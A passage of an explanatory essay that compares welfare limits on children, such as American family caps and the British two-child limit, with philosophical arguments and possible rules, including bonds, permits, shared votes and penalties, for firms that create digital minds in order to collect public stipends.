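Stateline, a state policy news service, reports that since the 1990s nearly half of American states have denied extra cash to mothers who had another child while on welfare. These family caps depended on when a child was born, whereas the British limit depended mainly on how many children there were. Suppose two mothers each have three children. Under a family cap, a mother who had all three before she first claimed receives a grant that covers them all, while a mother who had her third while claiming receives a grant that covers only two. Under the British limit, both would have received payments for two.

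A family cap is closer to the other rules on self-created entitlements, because it applies only to a need that a parent added while already claiming benefits. It doesn't apply to parents who had their children before they needed support. The children who lose out are no more responsible for the added need than the children affected in Britain.

Reader and colleagues report that research on the caps has broadly found no effect on births. The best-known contrary result comes from New Jersey, where Rutgers University researchers reported in the 1990s that births had fallen and abortions had risen among women on welfare. Most later studies that compared many states did not find the same. In PBS's *Growing number of states repeal family welfare caps*, Raymond Castro, a policy analyst who criticised New Jersey's cap, argues that it made women's children much poorer without changing the women's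 choices. Jessica Bartholow, who campaigned against California's cap, says its message to poor women was that they should not conceive and should seek permanent forms of birth control.

California repealed its cap in 2016. New Jersey effectively did so in 2018, after its previous governor vetoed two attempts, and Massachusetts legislators overrode a veto to repeal theirs in 2019. By then Illinois, Maryland, Minnesota, Nebraska, Oklahoma and Wyoming had also ended their caps. CBPP's *12 States Still Have Racist Policies Denying Benefits to Children*, a chart from a think tank that campaigns for repeal, counted 12 states that still had caps in about October 2020.

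### Burdening a child for the parents' conduct

In *Weber v. Aetna Casualty & Surety Co.* (1972), the US Supreme Court considered whether a state may disadvantage children because of what their parents did. Henry Stokes had died of injuries he suffered at work in Louisiana. He had lived with Willie Mae Weber, the child they had together, and four children from his marriage to another woman. His second child with Weber was born after he died. Louisiana's workers' compensation law ranked Weber's two children behind the other four because Stokes had not acknowledged them. State law did not allow him to acknowledge them because he was still married. The four older children's claims used up all the compensation available, so the two youngest received nothing.

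The Court held, by eight votes to one, that Louisiana could not treat Weber's children worse than the others. Justice Lewis Powell thought it unjust to burden a child in order to express disapproval of the parents, because legal burdens should have some connection with individual responsibility. He added that the burden would not deter the parents, because people do not avoid extramarital relationships on the grounds that a child might one day miss out on a compensation payment. The British evidence supports him on deterrence, since even the loss of a large and predictable payment changed few decisions about having children.

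*Weber* did not make every limit on children's benefits unlawful. Louisiana had ranked children in the same household by their parents' marital status, although all of them had lost the same father. A family cap instead reduces what the household receives as a whole. New Jersey's highest court upheld the state's cap in 2003, reasoning that the state did not have to pay more whenever a woman on welfare had another child. Like Lord Reed, the judges could treat the payment as the parent's and let the parent divide the money.

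### Claiming through a child

If the payment belongs to the parent, a parent who has lost the right to it may try to claim it in the child's name. English councils owe only short-term housing to people who became homeless intentionally. In *Regina v Oldham Metropolitan Borough Council ex parte Garlick and similar*, decided in 1993, parents in this position applied instead through a four-year-old, who had plainly not become homeless intentionally.

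The House of Lords held that councils did not owe the housing duty to dependent children. Lord Griffiths reasoned that such children depend on their parents, who decide where the family lives, so the real applicant was the parent. If the claim had succeeded, any parent of a young child could have avoided the rule on intentional homelessness in the same way.

A different law still gave the child some protection. In *Regina v Northavon District Council ex parte Smith* (1994), the House of Lords accepted that a child with nowhere to live is a "child in need", to whom social services owe separate duties. But it held that a request from social services did not revive the family's housing claim. Building's *A and W v Lambeth LBC, G v Tower Hamlets LBC* describes later claims by three mothers, one of whom a council had found intentionally homeless. They argued that social services should house them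 with their children, which would be better for the families and cheaper than taking the children into care. The Lords rejected the claims in 2003. A council can therefore shelter the child without rewarding the parent, but it may have to separate them to do so, which could harm the child more than poor housing would.

Catherine Zhu's parents had more success with a right that depended on where she was born. Her mother, Mrs Chen, was a Chinese citizen who travelled to Belfast to give birth in September 2000. At that time anyone born on the island of Ireland could become an Irish citizen, and an Irish citizen could live anywhere in the European Union, which then included Britain. Mrs Chen admitted she had chosen Belfast for this reason. The British government refused to let mother and daughter stay in Britain, and argued that the family was exploiting EU law improperly.

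In *Zhu and Chen* (2004), the European Court of Justice held that Catherine could live in Britain as long as she had health insurance and enough money, both of which her parents provided. Her mother could stay as well, because a small child cannot use a right of residence without someone to look after her. The parents' purpose made no difference, because Catherine had acquired her nationality lawfully and Britain could not add conditions to a nationality that Ireland had granted. The case was easier than *Garlick* in one respect, because the insurance and money conditions meant that British taxpayers should not have to support her.

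Ireland removed the incentive by changing its general rule. In June 2004, 79% of Irish voters approved a constitutional amendment that allowed the legislature to restrict citizenship by birth. An adviser to the European Court had already sided with Catherine, but the judgment was still four months away. Since January 2005, a child born in Ireland to foreign parents has generally become a citizen at birth only if one of them had lived there lawfully for three of the previous four years.

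Catherine kept her citizenship. Ireland changed the rule only for later births, which ended the scheme without taking the right from any child who already had it. But the new rule also excludes other children, such as those whose parents moved to Ireland for work two years before the birth, without nationality in mind.

### How well the defence of limits holds up

The best argument for limits on children's benefits is fairness to the people who pay for them. Wages do not rise when a worker has another child, so couples who support themselves have to consider whether they can afford one. They may reasonably object to funding an automatic increase in benefits for somebody else. This argument does not depend on whether the limits deter births, so the studies of births cannot refute it.

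The British figures weaken the argument, however. Of the households affected when the limit ended, 58% had earnings from work, so many of the people who lost money were also workers, the group the limit was supposed to treat fairly. Unlike an American family cap, the limit also applied to parents who had supported three children themselves until they became ill or lost a job, even though they had chosen responsibly by the argument's own standard.

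Fairness to payers might also justify a smaller payment for a third child, who can share a bedroom and wear an older child's clothes, but it is a weaker reason for paying no child element at all. The government never claimed that feeding a third child costs nothing. Opponents of the limit argued that an amount that is right for each child should be paid for every child.

A further argument, from parental responsibility, assumes that parents knew what their decision would cost them. The Cato Institute's *Does cutting child benefits reduce fertility in larger families?*, a brief on the births study, suggests that some parents may not have known about the limit. Unlike the rule on giving away savings, the two-child limit applied to people whether or not they knew about it. Even a parent who knew could not bear the whole loss alone, because a household that is £3,500 poorer has less to spend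 on all its children, including the first two.

The limit saved taxpayers money, as any cut to benefits would. It also determined who bore the cut, and these were mostly children who had no part in the decision and whose parents, for the most part, would have had them anyway.

### Where manufactured claimants differ from children

This evidence may not carry over to people who create claimants for money. The benefit rarely covers the cost of a child, and parents have many other reasons to want children, which remain when the benefit is removed. Without the stipend, the invented firm would only lose money on each mind, so it would have no reason to make another. American farmers and British landlords readily set up companies when a payment or a tax saving made it worthwhile, which suggests that profit-seeking creators respond to incentives much more than parents do.

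If refusing the stipend prevented 95% of the minds the firm would have made, only one mind would go without the stipend for every nineteen that were never made, the reverse of the British ratio. That would be a strong reason to refuse, provided the firm knew about the refusal before it made the minds.

However, the minds that did exist could suffer far more than a third child. The child still had a school, a doctor, child benefit, and usually parents who would go without things themselves. A captive mind might have no other income, and its host might care about it only as a source of revenue. Refusing to pay would then do the most harm to minds whose creators had the worst motives. A ruthless firm could exploit this by creating a million minds first and leaving the government to choose between paying for them and letting them stop, though this would work only if the firm expected the government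 to give in.

Creators may also have mixed reasons, as parents do. A company that sells digital companions to paying customers would make most of them without a stipend, but would also collect one if the law offered it. Denying the company the stipend would prevent few creations, so the British experience may be a better guide to such a case than the invented firm.

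## Who should pay for a claimant someone chose to create

To support a claimant without rewarding its creator, a state could pay the claimant and charge the creator. Philosophers have debated this idea mostly in the case of parents. Magnusson (2018), in *Parental Justice and the Kids Pay View*, cites a report that put the average cost of raising a child in Britain to the age of 21 at £229,251. Once grown, children also have their own claims on public money and natural resources.

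### Rakowski's argument

Eric Rakowski, an American legal philosopher, argued in his 1991 book *Equal Justice* that parents should pay. His argument runs as follows:

1. A new person has a claim to a fair share of resources.
2. Other people did not choose to create that person.
3. People should bear the costs of their own choices.
4. So whoever created the new person should fund the share.

*Fairness, Costs, and Procreative Justice* (Elford, 2023) quotes Rakowski, who points out that babies "are not brought by storks whose whims are beyond our control". Particular people cause babies to exist, on purpose or through carelessness, so Rakowski asks what right two people have to make everyone else settle for less than a fair share. If storks did bring babies, each one would be "brute luck", meaning luck that nobody chose to risk, and everyone should share the cost.

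Olsaretti's *Egalitarian Justice, Population Size and Parents' Responsibility for the Costs of Children* illustrates the dispute with two adults who divide 60 units of resources equally. One of them then has a child, who adds nothing to the total.

| | Non-parent | Parent | Child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the birth | 30 | 30 | – |
| Everyone shares the cost | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| The parent pays | 30 | 0 | 30 |

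If everyone shares the cost, the non-parent loses 10 because of someone else's decision. Hillel Steiner and Peter Vallentyne, who defend charging the parent, compare the parent to a man who uses up 20 of his 30 units. He cannot demand half of the 40 that remain, because his right was to an equal share at the start. They see no reason to treat him differently if he creates a person instead.

Paula Casal and Andrew Williams reach a similar conclusion from Ronald Dworkin's theory of equality. Dworkin imagined shipwrecked people who divide up an island by auction, each with the same number of clamshells to spend. What each person gets therefore reflects what the others give up. If the islanders later had to support other people's children, the parents would be reducing the others' shares without compensating them. Casal and Williams would let people decide how many children to have, but think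 some injustice occurs unless each child's share comes out of the parents' own.

### Which costs people should bear

The premise that people should bear the costs of their choices does not specify which costs. Elford recounts Olsaretti's example of a reckless motorcyclist who injures herself. A belief in equality does not determine whether passers-by should leave her at the roadside, even if she might die, or how much she should pay for treatment if they take her to hospital.

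Rakowski's supporters can reply that a child is different because the cost falls on other people, who end up worse off through no choice of their own. But "worse off" can mean worse off than before or worse off than others, and Elford thinks the argument confuses the two. When everyone shares the cost in Olsaretti's example, the non-parent has less than before but as much as anyone else. Someone who objects only to unchosen inequality therefore has no complaint. Rakowski needs the further principle that people have a claim against others imposing costs on them.

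That principle is plausible in many cases. *What Do We Owe to Poor Families?* (Arneson, 2014) illustrates the view of Rakowski's side by comparing having a child to lighting a fire on one's own land and letting the smoke drift over the neighbours. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a child, unlike smoke, has a claim to a share. The non-parent's 30 units were a fair share when there were two people, but the dispute is about whether they still are when there are three.

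Arneson doubts that anyone owns a share of the Earth outright. He imagines four people who divide the Earth equally. Two of them then have two children, which leaves less for everyone. On Rakowski's view, the parents alone must provide for the children, and the other two each keep a quarter of the planet. Arneson thinks that all four hold their quarters partly as stewards for later generations and share a duty to bring those generations into existence. He compares them to people on a crowded beach who see someone drowning. Once one person starts a rescue, the others need not swim out, but they should help and share the burden.

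Arneson thinks people should add to the population if the Earth can support many more good lives. He admits that this premise is controversial, and many people would deny that anyone has a duty to increase the population. It might also commit him to more than he intends, because if digital minds had good lives and were cheap to run, the same reasoning could oblige the public to pay for enormous numbers of them.

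### Children as a benefit to everyone

Olsaretti's example assumes that the child contributes nothing, but most children grow up to work and pay taxes. Those taxes fund pensions for everybody, including people who never had children. Olsaretti argues that if a pension system shares the benefits of children this way, fairness to parents may require everyone to share the costs too.

Casal and Williams deny that such benefits create a debt, since parents usually have children for their own reasons and other people just happen to gain. Robert Nozick made a similar point with a man who throws books through other people's windows for exercise and then asks them to pay. The pension example is a good answer, because the state collects money from other people's grown children and pays it to pensioners, so pensioners do not just happen to gain.

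Olsaretti also questions what non-parents are entitled to. Most of what a society divides comes from an economy that would wind down if nobody had children. Suppose a non-parent would have 18 units if there were no children, 30 if every couple had two, and 27 if every couple had three. The third children reduce the non-parent's share by 3, but it is still 9 more than if nobody had children. Olsaretti argues that people have no right to the larger benefit, so they cannot complain about receiving the smaller one.

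Forbes (2026) argues from Dworkin's theory that a state might pay parents a market price for renewing the population, but that only parents should share the costs of children.

For created claimants other than children, the argument from benefits depends on what they contribute. Digital minds that did useful work and paid taxes might benefit the public more than children do. The thousand minds in the invented example have no income except their stipend, and their host keeps most of it. The public gains nothing from them, so the firm could not use this argument to avoid paying.

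### Creators who cannot pay

In Olsaretti's example, a parent who pays is left with nothing, and few children would do well with a destitute parent. The British two-child limit hurt children in a similar way. Thoma (2012) argues that giving children equal prospects and making parents pay for them would together demand too much in an already unjust society.

Rakowski's supporters can reply that their argument is about a society in which everyone started with a fair share, so it doesn't justify charging people who never had one. They can also accept that others must provide for a child whose parents can't. Olsaretti agrees that their view allows this, although on that view the payment is an injustice to taxpayers that prevents a worse one to the child. A state could pay the child first and recover from the parents only what they can spare. If the child's share is 30 and the parents can afford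 12, the public pays the other 18.

Arneson gives a further reason to help poor parents. For people with bad job prospects, raising children may be the only creative and fulfilling work available, and society may owe them the chance to do it. This reason does not apply to a profitable company that makes digital minds.

But a company that hosts the minds it makes could pass the charge on to them by raising the price of hosting. Patrick Tomlin has defended a similar arrangement for children, who would help pay for their upbringing once they are adults because they benefited from it. He thinks people can owe money for a benefit they never asked for if it was essential, they could not consent to it, and it could not wait until they could. For example, hikers trapped by an avalanche might owe a helicopter pilot part of the cost of rescuing them.

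Magnusson changes the example so that the pilot sets off the avalanche himself to play the hero. The hikers would then owe him nothing, since he created the need he met. Tomlin could object that the hikers were safe before the avalanche, whereas a child was not better off before it existed. Magnusson replies that the pilot is liable because he exposed people to a serious risk, and that parents do this too when they create someone who cannot survive without care. The invented firm resembles this pilot even more than most parents do, because it created the minds' need for computing in order to charge them for it.

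### Who decides the size of the share

A creator chooses to bring a new claimant into existence but does not control how much society will give it. If a legislature raises each mind's stipend from 100 to 150 a month, every existing mind costs more, although its creator has done nothing new. The cost then results partly from a political choice, so it seems unfair to hold the creator responsible for all of it.

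The objection that creators did not set the stipend is strongest against increases they could not have foreseen. A firm that knew the stipend was 100 when it made a mind can hardly complain about paying that amount, just as a motorcyclist who hits a parked car owes the cost of repairs despite not having set it. One solution is to charge creators for the stipend as it stood when they acted and have the public pay for later increases. This would also discourage voters from raising the stipend entirely at other people's expense.

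### Expensive tastes

In a 1981 essay, Dworkin discussed a simpler case of a person who creates a cost. He imagined a society in which everyone has the same amount of money and is equally satisfied. One man, Louis, then deliberately develops an expensive taste, perhaps for plovers' eggs and old claret, and needs more money to be as satisfied as before. A government committed to equal satisfaction would have to give it to him. Dworkin thought this was unfair, because Louis already had his share and other people would be paying for his choice.

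The philosopher G. A. Cohen replied in 1989 that Dworkin was right about Louis but wrong about expensive tastes in general. Dworkin held that people should pay for any taste they are glad to have. Cohen thought they should pay only for tastes they could have avoided or could now lose. In his example, Fred loves fishing, which is cheap, and Paul loves photography, which is expensive. If Paul can't help loving photography, he may have a claim to assistance. In a later essay, Cohen argued that even people who chose to develop a taste might have a claim, because they did not choose its price.

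Suppose Louis cultivates a taste that costs 10 a month. If the government refuses to pay, Louis bears the cost of his own choice. Now suppose he instead creates a mind that needs 10 a month more than other minds. If the government refuses to pay, the mind goes without and Louis loses nothing. Louis would bear the cost of creating it only if he were charged.

Dworkin and Cohen would probably disagree about whether the mind has a claim to the extra 10. Cohen would say it does, because it did not choose its own design. Dworkin would allow help with a craving the mind wished it did not have, but not with a taste it was glad to have. Under Dworkin's theory, a manufacturer could therefore weaken a mind's claim by making the mind glad to have its expensive tastes. The disagreement matters less if the mind needs the money to survive, because neither philosopher treated survival as a taste.

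A mind that can copy itself and merge again is harder to classify. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, imagine one that splits into a million minds, each of which applies for unemployment benefit and votes before they all merge again. If the copies do merge, refusing the benefit mainly affects the mind that made the plan, as with Louis, but any copies that decide to stay separate are new claimants with needs of their own.

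### What creators owe to the minds they make

Rakowski's argument concerns what creators owe their fellow citizens, but creators may also owe something to the beings they create. Schwitzgebel and Garza consider an owner who builds a robot for $1,000 and pays $10 a month to maintain it. The robot is as intelligent as a human and can feel joy and suffering. After two years the owner decides to spend the $10 on a magazine subscription instead. When the robot protests, the owner says that it should be grateful to have existed at all.

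Schwitzgebel and Garza compare the owner to a couple who painlessly kill their son on his ninth birthday because they would rather buy a boat. The couple would never have had him if they had expected to support him until he was eighteen, and he has had eight happy years, but neither fact justifies killing him. In their view, people who create a mind like the robot take on a responsibility as serious as a parent's. They owe it more than they would owe a human stranger because they are responsible for its existence and often for its character. Someone who can set a mind's usual level of happiness has more control over it than any parent has over a child. People who buy or adopt such a mind have similar duties.

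*Ten arguments for digital minds governance* also argues that developers will have positive duties to support the minds they create, beyond a duty not to harm them. Most parents support their children without legal pressure, but developers may lack a parent's instincts, as Shulman and Bostrom also noted, and may not realise that their systems matter morally. The law may therefore have to enforce these duties. The essay adds that digital minds may be cheap to copy but expensive to protect, and that a state can protect only a limited number.

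Vallentyne (2002), in *Equality and the Duties of Procreators*, separates parents' duties to their children from their duties to other people. He thinks the only special duty parents owe their children is to ensure that the children's lives are likely to be worth living, which is less than Schwitzgebel and Garza would ask of a mind's creator. He thinks parents also have a duty not to disadvantage other people, whether because their children violate other people's rights or because the children's claims reduce what others receive. A firm could fulfil one duty and neglect the other, by keeping its minds happy at the taxpayers' expense or by repaying the treasury in full but treating the minds badly.

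The claimant's share and the creator's liability are therefore separate questions. If each mind has a claim to 100 a month, it should receive 100 whether its creator can pay all of that, part of it or nothing. The invented firm makes 80 a month from each mind, so a charge of 80 would remove its profit and a charge of 100 would make it lose 20. If the firm went bankrupt without having posted a bond, taxpayers would have to pay the whole 100.

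## Rules that would leave the creators of digital minds no gain

If the firm had posted a bond before making any minds, taxpayers would not have to pay the whole stipend after its bankruptcy. Shulman and Bostrom suggest such a bond, large enough to meet the offspring's needs, for their imagined world in which garden debris becomes a baby within minutes. The state might instead issue a limited number of permits to reproduce. They judge whether similar rules would be fair to digital minds by asking whether people would accept them for humans who could reproduce that fast.

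### Bonds, permits and shared votes

Anyone rich enough could post a million bonds, but a quota of permits limits rich and poor alike. Even a loose quota would slow growth a great deal. The hypothetical population of 1,000 minds that doubled every month passed nine million within fourteen months. If each mind could make only one copy every 25 years, reaching nine million would take more than 300 years.

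The government would also have to decide who gets the permits. If it auctioned them, firms that expected to make 80 a month from each mind would bid against each other until most of that gain went to the treasury, but the minds would be no better off.

Either rule must define the systems it covers. Shiller points out that it is easier to tell which systems appear to matter morally than which ones do. A law would therefore probably have to rely on visible traits, so some firms would post bonds for systems that feel nothing.

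Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who duplicate themselves might have to share their voting power with the copies. If a voter made 99 copies, each of the hundred would have a hundredth of a vote, so the voter would gain nothing by copying. *Artificial Persons* (2026), which argues from John Rawls's political philosophy that an AI could be a person without having feelings, observes that "one person, one vote" assumes that people are easy to count. It may be unclear how many people to count when a system can copy itself and merge with the copies again. Having them all share one vote would avoid the need to count them.

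Vote-sharing suits copies of a voter better than minds that a firm designs, because a firm has no vote to share and its minds would have none. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that denying a political say to an AI with the abilities of an adult human would plausibly wrong it, because it has a strong interest in influencing the rules it lives under. Voters may be slow to agree. The median participant in Caviola and Saad's survey expected 50% of citizens to favour protecting digital minds from harm, but only 30% to favour civil rights beyond that.

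### Illegal copies and equal moral status

In their later paper, Bostrom and Shulman consider a harsher rule. A government might give copies made through illegal mass-replication less political power than similar minds with a different origin. This would reduce both the incentive to make such copies and their effect on politics.

The proposal seems to conflict with the principle of ontogeny non-discrimination, which appears in both papers. Under this principle, beings who function alike and have the same conscious experience have equal moral status, whatever their origins. An illegal copy and a lawful one may differ only in their origin.

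Bostrom and Shulman reply that equal moral status does not require identical treatment. Doctors who can save only one of two patients might choose the younger because that patient will benefit more. Parents can owe more to their own children while recognising that other children matter just as much. The law can also have overriding practical reasons to treat equals differently, as in their example of the illegal copies.

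The reply removes the contradiction but does not show that the limit is fair. Unlike the younger patient, who receives treatment because of her own interests, the copy loses political power because of what somebody else did. Its position is much like that of the two children in *Weber*, whom Louisiana ranked last because their parents were not married. A better argument for the limit is that nobody has a reason to make copies for their votes if those votes do not count.

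Even so, a lifelong limit would be hard to defend by Shulman and Bostrom's test. If a man illegally made a thousand adult clones of himself to win an election, most people would probably agree that the clones should not decide it. Fewer would agree that the clones should still have no vote thirty years later, when they had jobs and opinions of their own. A law could instead make illegal copies share their creator's vote at first and give them full votes later, just as children have to wait until adulthood. It would also have to cap the number of new full votes each year, because otherwise a patient creator could still gain the extra votes by waiting.

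Bostrom and Shulman's example concerns political power, not protection or support. A copy can live well without a vote, but it needs computing power to live at all.

### Six rules for the firm with a thousand minds

In the invented example, 1,000 minds each receive a stipend of 100 a month and pay all of it for hosting that costs the firm 20 to provide. Of the six rules below, only prefunding corresponds to a proposal by Shulman and Bostrom. The other five extend doctrines developed for people and companies. No court has applied any of them to a digital mind, so the results are inferences from the example.

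| Rule | Firm's monthly gain | Left to each mind after hosting | Treasury's monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 80,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Refuse the stipends | 0 if it stops the minds, −20,000 if it runs them | 0, and hosting is at risk | 0 |
| Cap the hosting charge at cost | 0 | 80 | 100,000 |
| Separate hosting from creation, with a rival charging 30 | 0 | 70 | 100,000 |
| Count the stipends against the firm | −20,000 | 0, and hosting is at risk | 0 |
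| Order disgorgement in the minds' favour | 0 | 80 | 100,000 |
| Require prefunding of the stipends | −20,000 | 0 | 0 |

Refusing the stipends works best before the firm has made any minds, because those that already exist bear the loss.

A cap on the hosting charge leaves each mind with 80, but officials must know what hosting costs. If they allow a margin of 10%, the firm makes 2 a month from each mind, so it can still earn 80,000 a month by making 40,000 minds. It also has a reason to inflate its costs, because raising them from 20 to 50 would raise its margin from 2 to 5. The cap must also cover every payment from the mind to its creator, or the firm will start charging for repairs and upgrades. Separating hosting from creation avoids most of these calculations, provided the new host is independent of the firm and the minds can move.

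Neither of these two rules helps taxpayers, who still pay 100,000 a month. Counting the stipends against the firm would help them, because the treasury would add the 100,000 to the firm's tax bill. Firms can often pass a charge on to their customers, but this firm cannot, because it already takes everything the minds have. It would lose 20,000 a month and would want to switch the minds off, so the law would also need to require it to keep them running.

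Disgorgement would produce the same figures as the price cap, but only after the firm had overcharged, and only if a legislature had made it a legal wrong to overcharge a captive mind. A court would divide the firm's net profit of 80,000 among the minds. If they were still captive, the firm could take the money back by raising the next month's charge to 180. Disgorgement therefore works only together with a cap or a right to move.

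Prefunding means the firm pays for the stipends before it creates the minds. If a fund earns 0.25% a month after inflation, it needs 40,000 to pay one mind 100 a month indefinitely, so the firm must deposit 40 million for 1,000 minds. The fund pays the minds 100,000 a month, which they hand to the firm, leaving it with 80,000 after costs. The firm could have earned 100,000 a month by investing the 40 million for itself, so it is 20,000 a month worse off.

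If the government also capped the hosting charge at cost, the firm would be 100,000 a month worse off and each mind would keep 80. Nobody would then make minds to collect their stipends, and any minds that existed would still have an income if their creator became insolvent. This combination is the best option for both the minds and the taxpayers, although a deposit of 40,000 would also prevent some useful minds from being created.

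The table assumes a fixed stipend. If payments rose with the strength of a mind's desires, the firm could increase the payments by design, for instance by making super-beneficiaries, which get unusually large benefits from resources. *Artificial Persons* explains that for Rawls, the weight of citizens' claims does not depend on how intensely they want something. Each citizen is owed a fair share of all-purpose means, such as income and basic liberties. A state that followed Rawls would therefore pay the firm nothing extra for installing stronger desires, but the firm could still gain by making more minds.

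### How large a penalty must be

The figures in the table also assume that officials always find the scheme. As with a tax scheme, a creator who escapes notice keeps the gain, while one who is caught loses it and pays a penalty. If g is the gain and p the chance of detection, the scheme stops being worthwhile on average once the penalty is at least

g × (1 − p) ÷ p.

If g is 100 and p is 0.25, the penalty must be at least 300. At a penalty of 300, the creator has a three-in-four chance of gaining 100 and a one-in-four chance of losing 300, so the expected gain is zero. For the firm in the example, the penalty would be 240,000 for each month's gain of 80,000.

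Economists reason similarly about compensation for harm. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that to deter harm, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages only if the person responsible had a significant chance of escaping liability. Richard Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, examines what he calls the multiplier principle, under which the penalty equals the harm divided by the chance of punishment. In his example, a violation has a one-in-four chance of punishment, so the penalty is four times the harm. The 300 above fits this pattern, since the creator who is caught loses 400 in all, four times the gain.

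Setting the penalty at a multiple of the harm makes people pay for the damage they do, but they may still go ahead if the activity is worth more to them than that. Multiplying the gain instead leaves them no reason to go ahead, which suits creators who make minds only to collect stipends, because nothing in the scheme is worth preserving. Craswell also warns that the simple formula is not right for every penalty system, and that the best penalty can be lower or, in some systems, higher.

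A large penalty does not deter someone who cannot pay it. If a creator has only 100 to lose besides the gain of 100, no fine will deter the scheme unless the chance of detection is at least 50%. Better detection would help more. Raising the chance from 25% to 80% would cut the necessary penalty from 300 to 25. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a digital inspector could search private computers, report only whether a crime was taking place, and discard its memories of everything else. The law should keep any fine separate from money reserved for hosting, or the minds may end up paying it.

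### Creators who are missing, abroad or copies themselves

A bond provides for minds whose creator later becomes insolvent, but not for minds made secretly by someone who then disappeared. The state could pay for these minds from a levy on lawful creators. If 2% of minds had no known creator and each needed 100 a month, the levy on every other mind would be about 2 a month. If hosts were liable for every abandoned mind they found on their machines, they might delete the minds instead of reporting them, so a host that reports promptly should owe nothing.

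A firm could also make its minds in a country that requires no bond and then transfer them to one that pays stipends. The second country might require five years' residence before paying them. Hosting a mind for those 60 months would cost the firm 1,200, which it would recover in 15 months once it began to make 80 a month. A waiting period alone would not deter a patient firm. Requiring the bond from whoever brings the mind into the country would work better, since that person or the local host is likely to have assets there. A mind that had fled mistreatment abroad would need an exception. To stop its creator from sending others the same way, the state could place such minds with an independent host.

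A digital mind that copies itself is harder to deal with. A mind that lives on 100 a month cannot deposit 40,000, and if it copies itself anyway, neither it nor the copy can repay the treasury. Bostrom and Shulman count whoever causes an instance to exist as a creator, so the original is responsible, but the copy also remembers deciding to make the copy. They suggest that closely related instances might share rights and responsibilities, much as people remain responsible for what they did when they were younger.

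Under a rule that denies creators any gain, the original and its copies could share one stipend. If the stipend were 100 a month and hosting cost 20 per mind, it would support five minds but not six. Sharing seems fair if the copies remember planning to live at public expense, because they resemble a person who gives away savings to claim a benefit. It would be unfair if a thief had copied the mind from a stolen file, since neither the original nor the copies chose to make the copies. A copy's claim to its own income also grows stronger over decades of living separately.

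Mixed motives cause less trouble, because most of these rules do not depend on the creator's purpose. Suppose a customer pays a company 50 a month for a digital companion that costs 20 to run, so the company makes 30. If the company also collects the companion's stipend of 100 as a hosting fee, it makes 130. Charging the company 100 returns its profit to 30, whether it made the companion for the customer, the stipend or both. The company can then continue its ordinary business and keep hosting the companion. Purpose would still matter for the penalty, which should fall mainly on creators who hid what they were doing.

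### Creators who do not want money

Suppose a rich man makes a million minds only because he wants them to be happy. He charges them nothing, so he has no profit that a court could order him to hand over. Every payment that makes the minds better off also gives him what he wanted. The state can remove this gain only by withholding something from the minds. Taking money from him afterwards would not remove it, because the minds would be just as happy.

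If a creator has fully funded his digital minds, taxpayers have little reason to complain about the money, though they might still object that the minds use scarce energy or receive votes. If he has not funded them, a charge will deter him only if he would rather keep the money than have the minds exist. The deterrence condition is hard to apply because nobody can say how much he values their happiness. He may gladly pay a penalty of 300 for something a profit-seeking firm would value at 100.

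The problem is more serious if the creator wants minds that share his values. Suppose 400,000 of a country's million voters support a cause and the other 600,000 oppose it. Adding 200,001 voters who support it would change the result. At the same rate of return as before, a fund of 8,000 could pay for one mind's hosting indefinitely. A billionaire could therefore buy a permanent majority by posting bonds worth about 1.6 billion.

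The new voters might be well informed, sincere and content, and their creator would never need to ask them for anything. A rule against passing benefits back to the creator would not apply, because he gains when they vote as they think best. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a democracy must either regulate their creation or change the rule of one person, one vote.

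One such change would be to give digital minds a fixed collective share, such as the right to elect 20% of a parliament, however many of them there were. New minds could not reduce the influence of humans, but they could reduce that of other digital minds. If 100,000 minds already shared the 20% and a creator added 900,000 who agreed with him, his minds would control 90% of that share, or 18% of the parliament. The earlier minds would lose most of their influence although they had done nothing wrong. A collective share of public money has the same weakness, so both kinds of share work better with a limit on creating new minds.

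Rule-makers might also want to create minds that agree with them. To protect humans after digital minds outnumber them, Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of contented digital minds who want to uphold the arrangement. This is the same method the billionaire uses, though for a more attractive cause. They acknowledge that engineering a mind's preferences to secure its consent may be objectionable, and compare it with altering the genes of human children to give them particular dispositions. If a limit applied to private creators but not to governments, whoever was in power could create their own supporters.

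### What limits on creation would cost

Limits on creating minds restrict reproduction, a freedom that many people consider fundamental for humans. Bostrom and Shulman think this freedom would need adapting for AIs with superhuman abilities to reproduce, just as campaign finance laws may restrict what billionaires can spend on political speech. A quota can still allow a mind to have some offspring, as those laws still allow billionaires to speak.

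Companies have a weaker claim to this freedom. Bradley and Saad discuss an imaginary company that creates a digital emulation of a human brain. Raising children is an important part of a worthwhile life for many humans, but a company has no welfare, so it cannot benefit in this way from creating a mind. The company also cannot easily appeal to personal autonomy, because the mind it creates would be dangerous enough that people would have to restrict that mind's own freedom to reproduce.

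Both arguments are convincing against the firm with a thousand minds, but less so against an individual digital mind that wants a child to care for, because that mind may have welfare and may pose no danger. A fair system might therefore reserve some permits for individuals who show they can support their offspring, and require companies to fund every mind in advance.

A quota would also prevent good lives from beginning. Shulman and Bostrom note that on views that place great value on creating good new lives, failing to fill the future with super-beneficiaries would be a catastrophe. Other philosophers think that morality concerns only people who exist or will exist anyway, and gives no reason to create more. If the strict form of that view is right, preventing a happy life wrongs nobody. Shulman and Bostrom object that the strict form also implies that people have no moral reason to limit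 climate change for the sake of future generations. A third group thinks there is no duty to create happy minds but a strong duty not to create miserable ones, which supports requiring proof of decent conditions before granting a permit.

Slowing the creation of digital minds sacrifices much less than banning it permanently. Bostrom and Shulman point out that if outcomes are judged by the total well-being of everyone who ever lives, a good life has the same value whenever and wherever it takes place. People who hold this view can accept a slow start if it makes a large and happy population more likely later. They have more to fear from an early failure that turns the public against digital minds altogether.

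*Ten arguments for digital minds governance* similarly suggests that a minimal system focused on preventing the creation of digital minds might be best in the near term. Making them full participants in markets and the legal system would be extremely difficult at first, and an attempt that harmed humans could provoke a backlash. The essay also argues that a government is illegitimate if it upholds the rights of only a small part of the population it governs. A single developer could quickly put a government in that position by mass-producing minds on its territory. Limiting their creation avoids this problem, which would remain if the minds existed but were denied votes.
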